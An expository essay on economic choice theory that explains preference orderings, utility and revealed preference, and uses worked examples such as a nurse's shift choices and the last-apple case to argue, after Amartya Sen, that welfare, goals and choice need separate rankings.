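# Welfare, Goals and Choice: Why One Preference Ordering Is Not Enough to Model an Agent

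## What a preference ordering is and the jobs it is given

In economics and decision theory, a preference ordering is a ranking, with ties allowed, of the things an agent might choose. Economists use it to predict behaviour by assuming that the agent chooses an available option that no other available option outranks. They also use it to judge policies, counting a change as an improvement for a person when it moves that person up the ranking. In everyday explanations of behaviour, the same ranking represents the person's goals. Since the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen and others have argued that these uses need separate rankings, which may match when someone buys groceries but differ when the same person votes or looks after a parent.

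The formal apparatus behind a preference ordering is small. Most of the trouble comes from the words that economists attach to it.

### Options, menus and orderings

An *option* is anything an agent could choose. For Ana, a nurse who eats in her hospital's canteen, soup is an option. A *menu* is the set of options available on one occasion, such as soup and fish on Monday, or soup, fish and pasta on Tuesday. The description of an option must include whatever matters to the agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, remarks that he has no preference between a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer as such. He has one preference between them with his breakfast cereal and another on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn.

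A *binary relation* either holds or does not hold between any two things taken in a given order. For example, "at least as heavy as" is a binary relation over parcels. The relevant one here is weak preference, written x ≽ y and usually read "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers x to y when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and is indifferent between them when both hold.

Economists ordinarily require weak preference to meet two conditions. The first is *completeness*, which requires that for any x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. Ana meets this condition if she can rank every pair of dishes, ties included. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a person for whom completeness may fail because she cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. She is not indifferent, since indifference is the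 result of a comparison and she has not managed to make one.

The second condition is *transitivity*: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. If Ana ranks pasta over fish and fish over soup, she must rank pasta over soup. Real people break this rule fairly easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a one-grain difference is indifferent between any two adjacent cups but prefers the first cup to the last.

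The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to get C, pays again to get B, and pays a third time to get A back, which leaves her thirty cents poorer. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, object that textbooks use this story to support a theory of how people do behave, when it gives a reason why people ought to have transitive preferences.

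A *preference ordering* is a complete and transitive binary relation, such as Ana's ranking of pasta over fish over soup. A separate object, the *choice function*, describes what the agent does by assigning to each menu the option or options the agent picks from it. Ana's choice function might assign fish to Monday's menu and pasta to Tuesday's.

The textbook theory ties the two together with one formula. Where B is a menu and C(B) is what the agent chooses from it,

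C(B) = { b in B : b ≽ a for every a in B }.

The formula means that the agent picks an option at least as good as everything else on the menu. Orderings are appealing because this rule summarises a great deal of behaviour compactly. Ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more, and a single ranking of the ten determines the choice from every menu, except when options tie.

### Utility as a way of numbering the ranks

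A *utility function* u assigns a number to each option so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Scores of 3 for pasta, 2 for fish and 1 for soup represent Ana's ranking, and so do scores of 100, 2 and −7. Hausman suggests picturing an agent who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and ties on the same line. Any numbering of the lines that increases up the page is a utility function for her. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers mean nothing, so economists call this kind of utility *ordinal*. Theories of choice under risk give the gaps a meaning, but they still derive the numbers from preferences.

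A relation can have a utility function only if it is complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive among numbers. For a finite set of options, these two conditions are also sufficient.

With a continuum of options, a ranking can be complete and transitive and still be impossible to represent with numbers. In Hausman's example, Helen ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive. Suppose that numbers represented it. At each level of fuel efficiency, a quick car would score higher than a slow one, so each level would occupy a separate stretch of the number line. Every stretch contains a fraction, so each level would have a fraction of its own. But fractions can be listed one after another and the levels of a continuum cannot, so there are too few fractions, and numbers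 cannot represent Helen's ranking.

Economists rule out rankings like Helen's by also requiring continuity, which means that if x outranks y, then anything close enough to x also outranks y, and x also outranks anything close enough to y. Gérard Debreu's 1959 theorem guarantees that a complete, transitive and continuous ordering of the bundles of goods in consumer theory has a continuous utility function.

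None of this refers to pleasure, benefit or purpose. When an economist says that Ana maximises utility, they mean that she never chooses a dish when a higher-ranked one is available, not that she wants utility in addition to lunch.

### From satisfaction to an index of choice

The word "utility" used to mean more than it does now. For Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, utility was a matter of pleasure and pain. He thought these could in principle be calculated, and that they both governed what people do and set the standard for what they ought to do. On that view, there is a good reason to use one quantity both to explain a person's behaviour and to measure how well the person's life is going. Jevons, Menger and Walras, who made utility maximisation central to economics in the 1870s, inherited the word from this tradition. Francis Edgeworth declared in 1881 that the first principle of economics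 was that self-interest alone moves every agent, although he thought that most actual people were, in his phrase, impure egoists.

Economists then removed the psychology in stages. Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in the following years criticised the reliance on quantities of pleasure. Pareto argued that nobody could measure them accurately, so social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons of more and less. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen went further, arguing that economics should drop measurable utility altogether, but they still took preferences to be mental evaluations that lie behind what people do.

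The turning point came in 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed in an article to "start anew" and drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Economists would define or infer preference from observed choice. This is the doctrine of *revealed preference*. For example, if Ana takes fish when she could have had soup, she has revealed that she ranks fish at least as high as soup.

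For the doctrine to yield an ordering, the agent's choices must be consistent. The standard test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that if she chooses x from a menu that also has y, she never chooses y without also choosing x from any menu that has both. Ana fails the test if she takes fish from soup, fish and pasta, and then takes only soup from soup and fish. An agent who passes it on a record that covers every menu of two or three options behaves as if she had a complete and transitive ordering. To prove this, let xRy mean that the agent chose x from some menu containing y.

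- R is complete, because she must choose something from the menu {x, y}.
- R is transitive. Suppose that xRy and yRz, and look at her choice from {x, y, z}. If she chooses z there, the axiom requires her to choose y too, and if she chooses y it requires x. So x is among her choices whatever happens, and z was available, which gives xRz.

The options that R ranks highest in each menu are then exactly the ones she chose. Economists have sometimes read too much into this result. R is the choice function written in another form. Blume and Easley note that an observer who knows someone has chosen consistently from one collection of menus cannot infer from that consistency what she will choose from a menu outside it.

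In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) worried that the revealed preference approach is circular, because it explains behaviour by preferences and defines preferences by behaviour. He accepted Samuelson's reply that the approach requires choices to be consistent, which observation could refute, but added that such a refutation is hard to obtain in practice. A person who eats fish on Monday and soup on Tuesday from the same menu may be inconsistent, may like variety, or may have changed her mind.

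How far Samuelson meant to go is disputed. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviewed what Samuelson wrote as a doctoral student between 1936 and 1940 and concludes that he advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. Moscati therefore calls the familiar picture of Samuelson as a young behaviourist trying to rid economics of mental states misleading. Most economists did not adopt the radical version of the proposal, but its language is still in use. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, two prominent theorists, wrote in 2008 that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonyms in the standard approach.

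### Three jobs for one ordering

By the middle of the twentieth century, economists had dropped the psychology that once justified using utility for everything, but they went on using it that way. Late in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools," Sen complained that economic theory assigns a person a single preference ordering and uses it, as need arises, to represent his interests, his welfare, his view of what ought to be done, and what he in fact does. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked. He answered that a person with no use for the distinctions among these things would be something of a fool.

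The uses of a preference ordering that Sen complained of fall into three groups: describing a person's choices, representing their motives, and representing their welfare. Representing the person's interests falls under welfare, and representing their view of what ought to be done falls under motives, at least where they act on that view.

Suppose Ana's ward has a day shift and a night shift left to fill. She has first pick, and she takes the night shift so that a colleague can hear his daughter play in a concert. The rota is a complete record of her choice, but it doesn't show her motive. An observer would have to ask her about that or look at what else she did that week. Evidence of whether the night shift left her better off would come from her sleep, her health, her pay and how she felt about the shift. Someone could know Ana's choice, her motive or her welfare and still be wrong about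 the other two.

Economists need the second job done as well as the first. Hausman gives the example of private prisons, which Hillary Clinton had proposed to shut down. Their shares rose sharply when Donald Trump won the 2016 election, because investors wanted higher returns and believed that these shares would now provide them. Investors can choose shares but cannot choose returns directly, so they have not revealed their preference for higher returns by choosing between returns. This is one reason Hausman rejects revealed preference as an account of what economists mean by "preference", though he would keep a single meaning for the word.

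Welfare enters through a short argument that is easy to make without noticing:

1. Ana chose the night shift when she could have had the day shift.
2. So she preferred the night shift.
3. So the night shift was better for her.

The meaning of "preferred" changes at line 2. Line 2 follows from line 1 only if "preferred" has its revealed-preference sense, that she chose the night shift over the alternative. But line 3 follows from line 2 only if it means that she ranked the night shift higher for her own good. Her choice doesn't establish that ranking, because she may have been thinking of her colleague, so no single sense of the word makes both steps valid.

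Even in the everyday sense of "preference", which leaves an agent's reasons open, the first step of inferring her preferences from her choices is unsafe, because choices also depend on beliefs. In Hausman's example, Romeo could have eloped with Juliet but takes poison in the tomb because he thinks she is dead, not because he prefers death to eloping.

Standard usage makes it easier to slide from what people choose to what is good for them. Textbooks introduce the symbol ≽ with the words "at least as good as", which Hausman finds surprising in a science that claims to describe behaviour without judging what is good. According to Econlib's short biography *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, revealed preference was meant to show from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. That inference may be sound in a model where people care only about their own consumption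 and know what they are buying, but it depends on those assumptions about people, which the mathematics of consistent choice does not supply.

We can define a person's preference as whatever she chooses, and her utility as the numbering of her preferences. Sen showed that if we then read "utility" in the old way, as her own good, an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all turn out to be pursuing their own interests in everything they do, so long as they are consistent. He notes that Joseph Butler was already preaching against this view in London in the 1720s. The view has no bearing on whether people are selfish, because no consistent behaviour could count against it.

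To infer line 3 from line 1, we must assume that Ana knew what she was choosing, considered only her own welfare and judged it correctly. All three assumptions may be true at the canteen counter, but one is false on the ward. To state them, we need separate terms for what she chooses, what she is trying to achieve and how well off she is. Sen's critique therefore leads to a choice relation, a goal relation and a welfare relation, and to the assumptions under which the three coincide.

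## Welfare, goals and choice as three separate relations

The three relations all compare options in pairs, so they can use the same list of options. Let x and y be any two things Ana could do.

- x W y means that x leaves Ana at least as well off as y. W is the *welfare relation*.
- x G y means that x achieves what Ana is trying to bring about at least as far as y does, whether or not it benefits her. G is the *goal relation*.
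- x C y means that Ana picks x when x and y are both available, or would as soon take x as y. C is the *choice relation*.

The letters are this report's notation, not Sen's. C alone stands for a relation between options, while C(B) still stands for what an agent chooses from the menu B.

C exists only if Ana's choices are consistent enough across menus, whereas W and G do not depend on her choosing anything. An unconscious patient may be better off with one anaesthetic than another, and a prisoner who cannot vote may still want his party to win.

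W can come from any account of welfare, whether based on pleasure, health or something else, unless that account defines a person's welfare as whatever she chooses. W and G may have gaps, since people cannot always compare two goals or two ways of living. Giving Ana complete and transitive rankings still helps, because it shows that the results don't depend on her rankings being incomplete or intransitive.

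In his work on ethics, Sen made a similar distinction between a person's well-being, roughly the things that make her life go well, and her agency, which covers the values and objectives she forms and pursues. Fulfilling an obligation exercises her agency but can lower her well-being. Sen held that the two need separate assessment even when they rise together. In *Commitment as Motivation*, the philosopher Cudd argues that the distinction fits badly into the standard economic model, which includes a person's well-being only to the extent that she ranks it in her preference ordering. If Ana never thinks about her blood pressure, the model leaves out its effect on how her life goes.

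### Three assumptions about self-interest

In a 1985 paper, "Goals, Commitment, and Identity", Sen split the idea of a self-interested agent into three assumptions. Davis (2004), in *Identity and Commitment*, quotes the wording that Sen later gave them, which comes to this:

- *Self-centred welfare*: nothing affects how well off a person is except what she consumes and whatever else makes her own life richer or poorer.
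- *Self-welfare goal*: her only goal is to maximise her own welfare.
- *Self-goal choice*: she bases her choices entirely on the pursuit of her own goals.

Self-centred welfare rules out both sympathy and antipathy, so a person who satisfies it cannot envy her neighbours. It also rules out caring about procedure. If Ana's welfare were self-centred, she would feel no worse about a night shift her manager assigned out of favouritism than about the same shift assigned by lot.

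Self-centred welfare ties W to facts about the agent's own life, self-welfare goal ties G to W, and self-goal choice ties C to G. If all three hold and the agent makes no mistakes, an economist can infer her goals from her choices, infer what is good for her from her goals, and trace that to her own consumption. Economists often assume all three, and Davis notes that they treat them as one assumption although Sen showed them to be independent. It is easy to imagine a person who violates any one of them but satisfies the other two.

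Ines cannot sleep when her sister is short of money, so her welfare is not self-centred: it depends partly on her sister's. Her only goal is her own peace of mind, and she pays her sister's rent to get it.

Tom violates the self-welfare goal condition because one of his goals has nothing to do with his own welfare. His welfare is self-centred, depending only on his own meals, health and company. He also wants a peat bog at the other end of the country to survive. His choices follow his goals, so he sends money for the bog every year, though he will never see it and giving the money brings him no satisfaction.

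Omar violates self-goal choice. His welfare depends only on his own comfort, which is also his only goal. On a crowded platform, he could skip the queue and get a seat without anyone objecting. He stands in line because the other passengers want seats too, not because he has adopted their comfort as a goal or fears a scolding.

Omar's case is the least secure of these, because some philosophers hold that people can act only on goals that are in some sense their own. If they are right, a case of habit may serve instead. A man who wants only to get home on a Saturday turns towards his office out of habit. Neither his own goals nor anyone else's guide the turn.

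Each assumption can hold or fail, which gives eight combinations. *Exploring Sen on self-interest and commitment* (2024) describes an eightfold pattern of this sort and illustrates it with an imagined dilemma in internet dating.

Economists can give up the assumption of self-centred welfare without losing much. Cudd calls it extremely unrealistic and says that most of economic theory can do without it. Gary Becker's economics of altruism, for example, includes other people's interests in the agent's own utility, which she still maximises. Cudd cites one partial defence, by Keith Dowding, who thinks that in models of whole markets the assumption is close enough to the truth to give correct estimates of demand. Giving up self-welfare goal is more serious, because a theorist can then still say that Tom maximises something, but not that it is his own welfare.

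### What guides the choice

The equation C = G is not enough to define self-goal choice, because the rankings C and G can match by accident.

Suppose a student nurse wants the sickest patients to get attention first, and she visits patients strictly in the order the ward sister has written on the board. The sister is a good judge and always lists the sickest first, so the student's choices match her goals on every menu. But if the sister listed the names alphabetically one morning, the student would visit the patients in that order. Her choice ordering C equals her goal ordering G, but self-goal choice fails because she is following the board, at least if following the board is not itself one of her goals.

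The equation can also fail while self-goal choice holds. In Hausman's example, Romeo acts only on his own goals and a false belief, and he ends up with an option he ranks far below eloping. So C and G can match without self-goal choice, and self-goal choice guarantees a match only under a further assumption about what the agent knows.

Similarly, self-welfare goal requires more than G = W. A gardener who thinks only of her roses may be better off exactly when they do better. Her goal and welfare rankings would then coincide, although she is not aiming at her own welfare.

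These assumptions therefore include claims about what an agent would do if circumstances changed. In *Identity, Commitment, and Morality*, Pauer-Studer (2006) describes self-goal choice as each individual pursuing her goals without being held back by any other value or norm. Cudd allows these goals to include another person's welfare, a moral aim or the norms of a group, provided that the agent has adopted them as her own, so an agent who lives entirely for famine relief can fully satisfy self-goal choice.

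Sen added that a person can also examine her values and objectives and choose in light of them. Davis and Pauer-Studer both treat this capacity for self-scrutiny as a fourth aspect of the self, though it does not add another ranking of options. G may change when Ana asks herself whether she ought to want what she wants, so any statement about her goal relation applies only to a particular time.

### Sympathy and commitment

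Sen had introduced the terms *sympathy* and *commitment* in "Rational Fools", eight years before the paper on the three assumptions. His example, which *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) reproduces, is of someone who knows that other people are being tortured. Her concern is sympathy if the knowledge makes her sick, and commitment if she feels no worse off but thinks that torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it.

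Sympathy conflicts with self-centred welfare, since the woman's welfare depends on what happens to strangers. As *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality* notes, sympathy leaves self-welfare goal and self-goal choice intact. She may campaign against torture purely to stop feeling sick, in which case she is pursuing her own welfare. Sen said that behaviour based on sympathy is egoistic in an important sense.

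The word "based" matters here. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, separates the feeling from the action that may follow. A person can feel sick at the news and do nothing, and then sympathy has affected W without affecting C. On Peacock's reading, an action is based on sympathy if it meets three conditions:

1. It raises another person's welfare.
2. It raises the agent's own welfare as well.
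3. The agent would not have done it without the prospect of that gain.

Someone who is sickened by the torture but would have campaigned anyway meets the first two conditions but not the last, because she feels sympathy but acts from another motive. Evidence that helpers feel better after helping therefore does not show that they helped in order to feel better, so experimenters have had to design studies that separate the motives.

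Sen wrote that uncertainty leaves the concept of sympathy unaffected but requires commitment to be reformulated. Peacock agrees that the feeling of sympathy is unaffected, but not that action based on sympathy is. When Ines pays the rent, she cannot be sure that the money will end her sister's worries. If she thinks it will with probability p, her anticipated gain is p times the relief she would feel, so her reason for paying depends on expected welfare, as it would for any other investment.

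Commitment is harder to define, and Sen gave two definitions. On the narrower one, a person acts from commitment when she chooses an act that she believes will leave her worse off than another available act. Because this definition depends on what she believes, it excludes people who harm themselves unknowingly. But it also excludes a person whose principles and interests favour the same act. Sen's wider definition includes a choice that happens to maximise the agent's anticipated welfare, as long as that is not her reason for making it. The test is whether she would have made the same choice if she had expected it not to maximise her welfare.

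Peacock raises a problem that the wider definition does not solve. Suppose a man visits a lonely neighbour for the pleasure of cheering her up, although he knows he would have enjoyed the cinema more. He acts to improve his own welfare, so his visit is based on sympathy. But he also believes another option would have left him better off, so the visit counts as commitment on Sen's narrower definition, even though Sen meant the two categories to contrast. Peacock therefore defines commitment entirely by the agent's reason, which must be one that would move her whatever she expected the act to do for her own welfare. The man would have stayed away if the visit gave him no pleasure, so he is not committed.

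The remedy works, but it means that nobody can identify commitment by measuring welfare, however accurately, because a committed choice can have any effect on the agent's welfare, from the best she could have had to the worst. Pauer-Studer disagrees, writing that commitment may or may not lower a person's welfare but does not raise it. Sen's wider definition counts against her view because it explicitly includes committed choices that serve the agent as well as possible.

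Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", that is, between C and W. Since the assumptions connect C to W through G, the separation can occur either between G and W or between C and G. G and W separate when the woman makes ending torture one of her goals and works towards it even though doing so reduces her own welfare. Self-welfare goal then fails, but self-goal choice still holds. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, identifies this case with the commitment of "Rational Fools". In his later work Sen also allowed C and G to separate. Someone who has not made ending torture a goal might join a boycott out of regard for people who have. If she does more than her own goals would lead her to do, self-goal choice fails.

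Commitment can be ordinary, and it is not always admirable. Sen's examples, some of which Cudd lists, include voting, telling the truth when lying would be advantageous, and working hard when nobody is checking. Many commitments are to a group larger than oneself but smaller than humanity, such as family, friends or a social class. Sen criticised Edgeworth for overlooking the claims these groups have on people, since Edgeworth defended egoism as a description of behaviour mainly by rejecting utilitarianism. Loyalty to such a group can serve a bad cause. Cudd adds the case of oppressed people who have come to believe that they deserve second-class treatment.

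Membership of a group can also affect all three relations at once. Davis quotes Sen as saying that identities such as nationality or union membership can shape how people view their welfare, their goals and their obligations. A dock worker may feel wretched when his union's strike goes badly (W), or want the strikers to win even if he gains nothing by it (G). He may also think the strike is a mistake and hope it ends tomorrow, but stay off work because his union voted for it. In that case his membership affects his choice (C) without changing his goals. In all of these cases, an observer would see him not working.

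### Ana's day off

Ana has a day off after a run of night shifts. She can rest at home (r), visit her sick uncle (v), or work a shift she promised to cover for a colleague (w). Suppose she knows what each would be like, so mistakes play no part.

- W ranks r, v, w. Sleep would do her the most good. The visit would tire her a little and the shift would tire her a lot.
- G ranks v, r, w. What she is trying to bring about is some company for her uncle and, failing that, a rested start to the week. Covering the shift achieves neither.
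- C ranks w, v, r. She has promised, so she works whenever the shift is an option. If it is not, she visits her uncle.

Four menus give her a choice. The table compares what she picks from each with what is best by W and by G.

| Menu | Best by W | Best by G | What Ana picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, v | r | v | v |
| r, w | r | r | w |
| v, w | v | v | w |
| r, v, w | r | v | w |

Her choices are consistent across all four menus. She picks w whenever it is available and v over r when it is not, so her choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. C is complete and transitive, and a utility function that assigns 3, 2 and 1 to w, v and r represents it.

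Yet C is the reverse of W. From every pair of options, Ana picks the one that is worse for her, and from the full menu she picks the worst option. The consistency test cannot detect this because it compares choices only with other choices, so any ranking passes if it is applied consistently. Observing more of Ana's choices would only further confirm C.

Some economists would reply that keeping the promise is just another of her preferences. If they mean it is one of her goals, then G should rank w first, and C and G would agree. But W would not change, so her choices would differ from her welfare as much as before.

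Now the hospital cancels the shift. The menu shrinks from three options to two, and Ana visits her uncle.

Ana has dropped from her first-ranked option to her second in C. An analyst who reads C as welfare will conclude that the cancellation has deprived her of the best available option, and might recommend compensation. But she has moved up from the worst option to the middle one in W, and from the worst to the best in G, since her uncle has company after all. The analyst has therefore reported a loss when Ana has gained in both her welfare and her goals. The rankings are ordinal, so they do not show how much she has gained.

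The analyst's error comes from using one ordering for both choice and welfare. If the same ordering determines what a person picks and measures how well off she is, removing an option can never make her better off, because she could already have picked any of the options that remain. Ana's case is possible only because the ranking that determines her choice differs from the one that measures her welfare.

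The analyst could try describing the options more finely. Visiting her uncle while breaking a promise is one option, and visiting him after the promise has lapsed is another, which we can call v\*. After the cancellation Ana gets v\*, not v, so C no longer implies that she has lost anything, but it doesn't imply that she has gained either. She has never faced a choice between w and v\*, because the promise bound her whenever w was available. Her choices therefore don't rank the two, so the analyst avoids the wrong answer but still can't tell whether the cancellation left her better or worse off.

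### One choice relation, many agents

Ana's colleague Bea has the same three options and makes the same choice from every menu. She has also promised to cover a shift and has a sick uncle. But Bea lives alone and finds days at home miserable. Working on the ward is best for her, visiting her uncle is second best, and staying home is worst. Her only aim for the day is to have a good one. Her W, G and C all rank w, v, r.

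A complete record of choices from these menus would not distinguish Ana from Bea. When the hospital cancels the shift, Ana gains and Bea loses, in both welfare and goals. An analyst who interprets C as welfare is right about Bea but wrong about Ana.

Without ties, three options can be ranked in six ways. Ana's choices fix C as one of these rankings, but W and G could each be any of the six, so 36 pairs of welfare and goal rankings fit the same choices. With ten options, there are more than 13 trillion such pairs.

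Two of Sen's assumptions reduce the number of possible pairs of W and G. If the analyst adds self-goal choice and assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, G must match C, but W could still be any of the six orders. If the analyst adds self-welfare goal instead, W and G must match each other, but their shared order could still be any of the six. Adding both leaves a single possibility, in which all three relations are the same. Self-centred welfare does not eliminate any of the 36 pairs, because it concerns what a person's welfare depends on and not how the options rank.

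The record of choices cannot show whether these assumptions are justified, because all 36 pairs fit it equally well. Sen made a related complaint about revealed preference in "Rational Fools". He said that the approach presumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations of which welfare is only one, and too little, because there are ways to learn about a person's preferences and welfare other than watching her choose. The hospital could learn a good deal about Ana and Bea by asking each how she felt when she heard that the shift was cancelled.

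## Choices that depend on the menu and on who is choosing

Ana and Bea each chose among resting, visiting and working in a way that fits a single ranking, so each has a choice relation. Many sensible people choose in ways that fit no ranking of their options, at least as an observer would naturally list them. Such a person has no C to compare with W or G unless someone describes the options differently.

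### When a choice relation exists

C compares two options at a time, but people often choose from longer menus. C describes all of an agent's choices only if she picks from each menu exactly those options that she would also pick against every other option on it, taken singly. Two conditions secure this, where "picks x" allows for ties:

- *Contraction*: if she picks x from a menu, she also picks x from any smaller menu that still contains it.
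- *Expansion*: if she picks x from each of two menus, she also picks x from the menu that combines them.

To prove this, suppose first that Ana picks x from a menu B. By contraction, she picks x from every pair {x, y} with y in B, so x C y for every y in B. Now suppose that x C y for every y in B. Then she picks x from each pair {x, y}. The union of these pairs is B, so by expansion she picks x from B.

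These two conditions do not make C transitive. An ordering requires a stronger expansion condition. If Ana would take either x or y from a menu, then both or neither must remain acceptable to her when options are added. Contraction and this stronger condition are equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference, provided the record covers every menu. If she always picks exactly one option, contraction alone is enough.

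Most of the dispute has therefore been about contraction, which economists also call Chernoff's condition or Sen's condition α. In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) compare four standard requirements and grant that contraction, the weakest of them, looks highly plausible.

### The last apple

The best-known counterexample comes from Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*. A dinner guest can take the one apple left in the fruit basket (y) or have nothing (x). She would like the apple, but she behaves decently and takes nothing. Had the basket held a second apple (z), she would have taken y. Her choices are:

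- C({x, y}) = {x}
- C({x, y, z}) = {y}

Contraction fails because she picks y from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which still contains it. If she would also leave z when z is the last apple, expansion fails too, since she picks x from {x, y} and from {x, z} but not from {x, y, z}. No relation between x and y could produce both of her choices, because picking y from the larger menu requires y C x and picking only x from the smaller one rules it out.

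Yet the guest has done nothing foolish. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. Unlike statements, which can contradict each other on their own, acts conflict only in light of what the person was trying to do. If the guest had cared only about getting fruit, leaving the last apple would have been a mistake, and the same two choices would have been inconsistent.

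The reason for a switch can be political. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) imagined a government that bans every newspaper except its own. A reader who might have bought the government's paper when others were on sale now buys none, in protest. If buying no paper counts as an option, her choices have the same form as the guest's.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had published cases of this kind in 1957. In one of them, an arbitrator choosing a settlement for two parties wants to spread disappointment evenly, measured by how far each party falls short of the most it could have got. Suppose the possible settlements, with the first party's payoff written first, are (10, 0), (5, 5), (4, 6) and (0, 10). Each party could have got 10, so the arbitrator chooses (5, 5), which leaves both 5 short. Without (10, 0), the first party can get no more than 5. The shortfalls are then 0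 and 5 under (5, 5), but 1 and 4 under (4, 6), so the arbitrator switches to (4, 6) and rejects from the smaller menu the settlement he chose from the larger one.

### When a new option carries information

In Luce and Raiffa's other case, a restaurant customer sees steak and fish on the menu and orders fish. The waiter then says that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer switches to steak. He wants neither of the new dishes, but in his experience only good restaurants serve them, and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak.

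*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) retells Sen's example of a person invited to tea by a distant acquaintance. The person accepts when the choice is between tea and staying at home, but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. Sen called this the *epistemic value* of a menu, meaning that an agent can learn something about the options from seeing what else is available.

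Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish these cases from those of the apple and the arbitrator. The customer's standard is good steak, which he can state without mentioning the menu. What else the restaurant serves affects only his information about whether the steak will be good. The dinner guest's standard is not to take the last fruit of its kind, and she cannot state it without referring to what is in the basket.

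The difference matters because the standard theory can accommodate a change of information fairly easily. Bossert and Suzumura distinguish the options the guest chooses between from the outcomes she cares about. She likes tea in a cocaine-free house best, then staying at home, then tea in a house with cocaine, then cocaine. When she is offered only tea, the house could be of either kind, and she may think the risk worth taking. Once the acquaintance also offers cocaine, accepting tea would lead to her third-ranked outcome, so she stays at home. Her ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive throughout. Her choice changes because her beliefs do, much as Romeo's choice reflected a belief about Juliet.

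### The identity of the chooser

Sometimes it matters who does the choosing. In Sen's 1997 paper, a guest arrives at a garden party and sees one chair that is plainly the most comfortable. He would be delighted if the host put him in it, but he takes a worse one if he has to choose for himself. Although he prefers sitting in the good chair, he does not want to be the person who grabbed it.

Sen distinguished two ways of describing such an outcome. The *culmination outcome* is the end result, here who sits where. The *comprehensive outcome* also includes how it came about, such as who chose and from which options. No stable ranking of culmination outcomes explains the guest's behaviour. He can still count as maximising something, because he may have a stable ranking of comprehensive outcomes, in which being given the best chair comes first, taking an ordinary one second and taking the best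 one last.

Chooser dependence also affects fiduciaries, people who choose on behalf of someone else. A trustee might invest his own savings in a friend's restaurant but refuse to invest a child's inheritance there, although he believes the odds are the same. Ana might leave the last apple when serving herself but take it when filling a plate for her uncle.

Comparing large menus with small ones would not reveal chooser dependence, because the trustee may satisfy contraction and expansion both when he invests his own money and when he invests the child's. When an observer pools the two records, however, the trustee appears to make different choices from the same menu. If his choices within each role are consistent, he has one choice relation as an investor and another as a trustee. Neither relation would predict what he does in the other role, and a question about "his preferences" over the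 two investments has no answer until someone specifies whose money it is.

### Maximising and optimising

Other choices violate the weak axiom because the agent cannot rank all the options, even though her standards, information and role stay the same. Sen used the term *decisional inescapability* for the fact that people may have to choose even when they haven't finished judging. For example, a patient may have to accept or refuse an operation by Friday while still unable to say which is better.

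Two definitions help describe such people. An agent *optimises*, as in the textbook rule, if she picks an option that she ranks at least as high as every other option on the menu. She *maximises*, in Sen's sense, if she strictly prefers no other option on the menu to the one she picks. Every optimal option is maximal, and the reverse also holds if her ranking is complete.

Optimal and maximal options differ when the ranking has gaps. In the old story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves because it cannot decide between two haystacks. If the donkey cannot compare the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal because no available option is better than either of them. Starving is not maximal, so a maximising donkey would eat from one of the haystacks.

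Gaps in a ranking do not always matter. A person who knows which of five objects she likes best can choose it without ranking the other four. She may also fill a gap by learning more or thinking longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some gaps could be filled in several ways and that others, such as the one between the pyramids and the panda, may never be filled.

Maximising with gaps leaves traces in the record of choices. Suppose Ana has two job offers, one in research and one on a ward, and cannot rank them. The ward manager then offers £500 a year more. Ana prefers the better-paid ward job to the original one, but she still cannot rank either against research. (Had she been indifferent between research and the original ward job, the extra £500 would have settled it.) If she maximises, she might pick as follows:

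| Menu | What Ana might pick |
|---|---|
| research, ward | either |
| research, ward + £500 | either |
| ward, ward + £500 | ward + £500 |
| all three | research or ward + £500 |

Contraction and expansion both hold, so C exists. But C ranks research level with each ward job and one ward job above the other, so C is not transitive and no utility function represents it. The weak axiom also fails, because Ana would take the original ward job when research is the only alternative, but when all three jobs are on offer she might take research and never takes the original ward job.

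An observer would also misread her goals. C contains a tie between research and the ward, where G has a gap.

Limited attention can also make choices depend on the menu. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, formalizes *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough. Tyson shows that weakening the contraction condition is equivalent to dropping the assumption that the agent fully perceives his preferences among the available options. A diner choosing from forty dishes may settle on one that he would reject if it were one of three.

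### Describing the options more finely

A defender of the standard theory can reply that the observer described the dinner guest's options badly. Taking the last apple and taking an apple when another remains are different acts. The guest ranks taking an apple when another remains first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third. This ordinary ordering produces both of her choices. On this description, her choices satisfy contraction, because the option she took from the fuller basket was not on the smaller menu.

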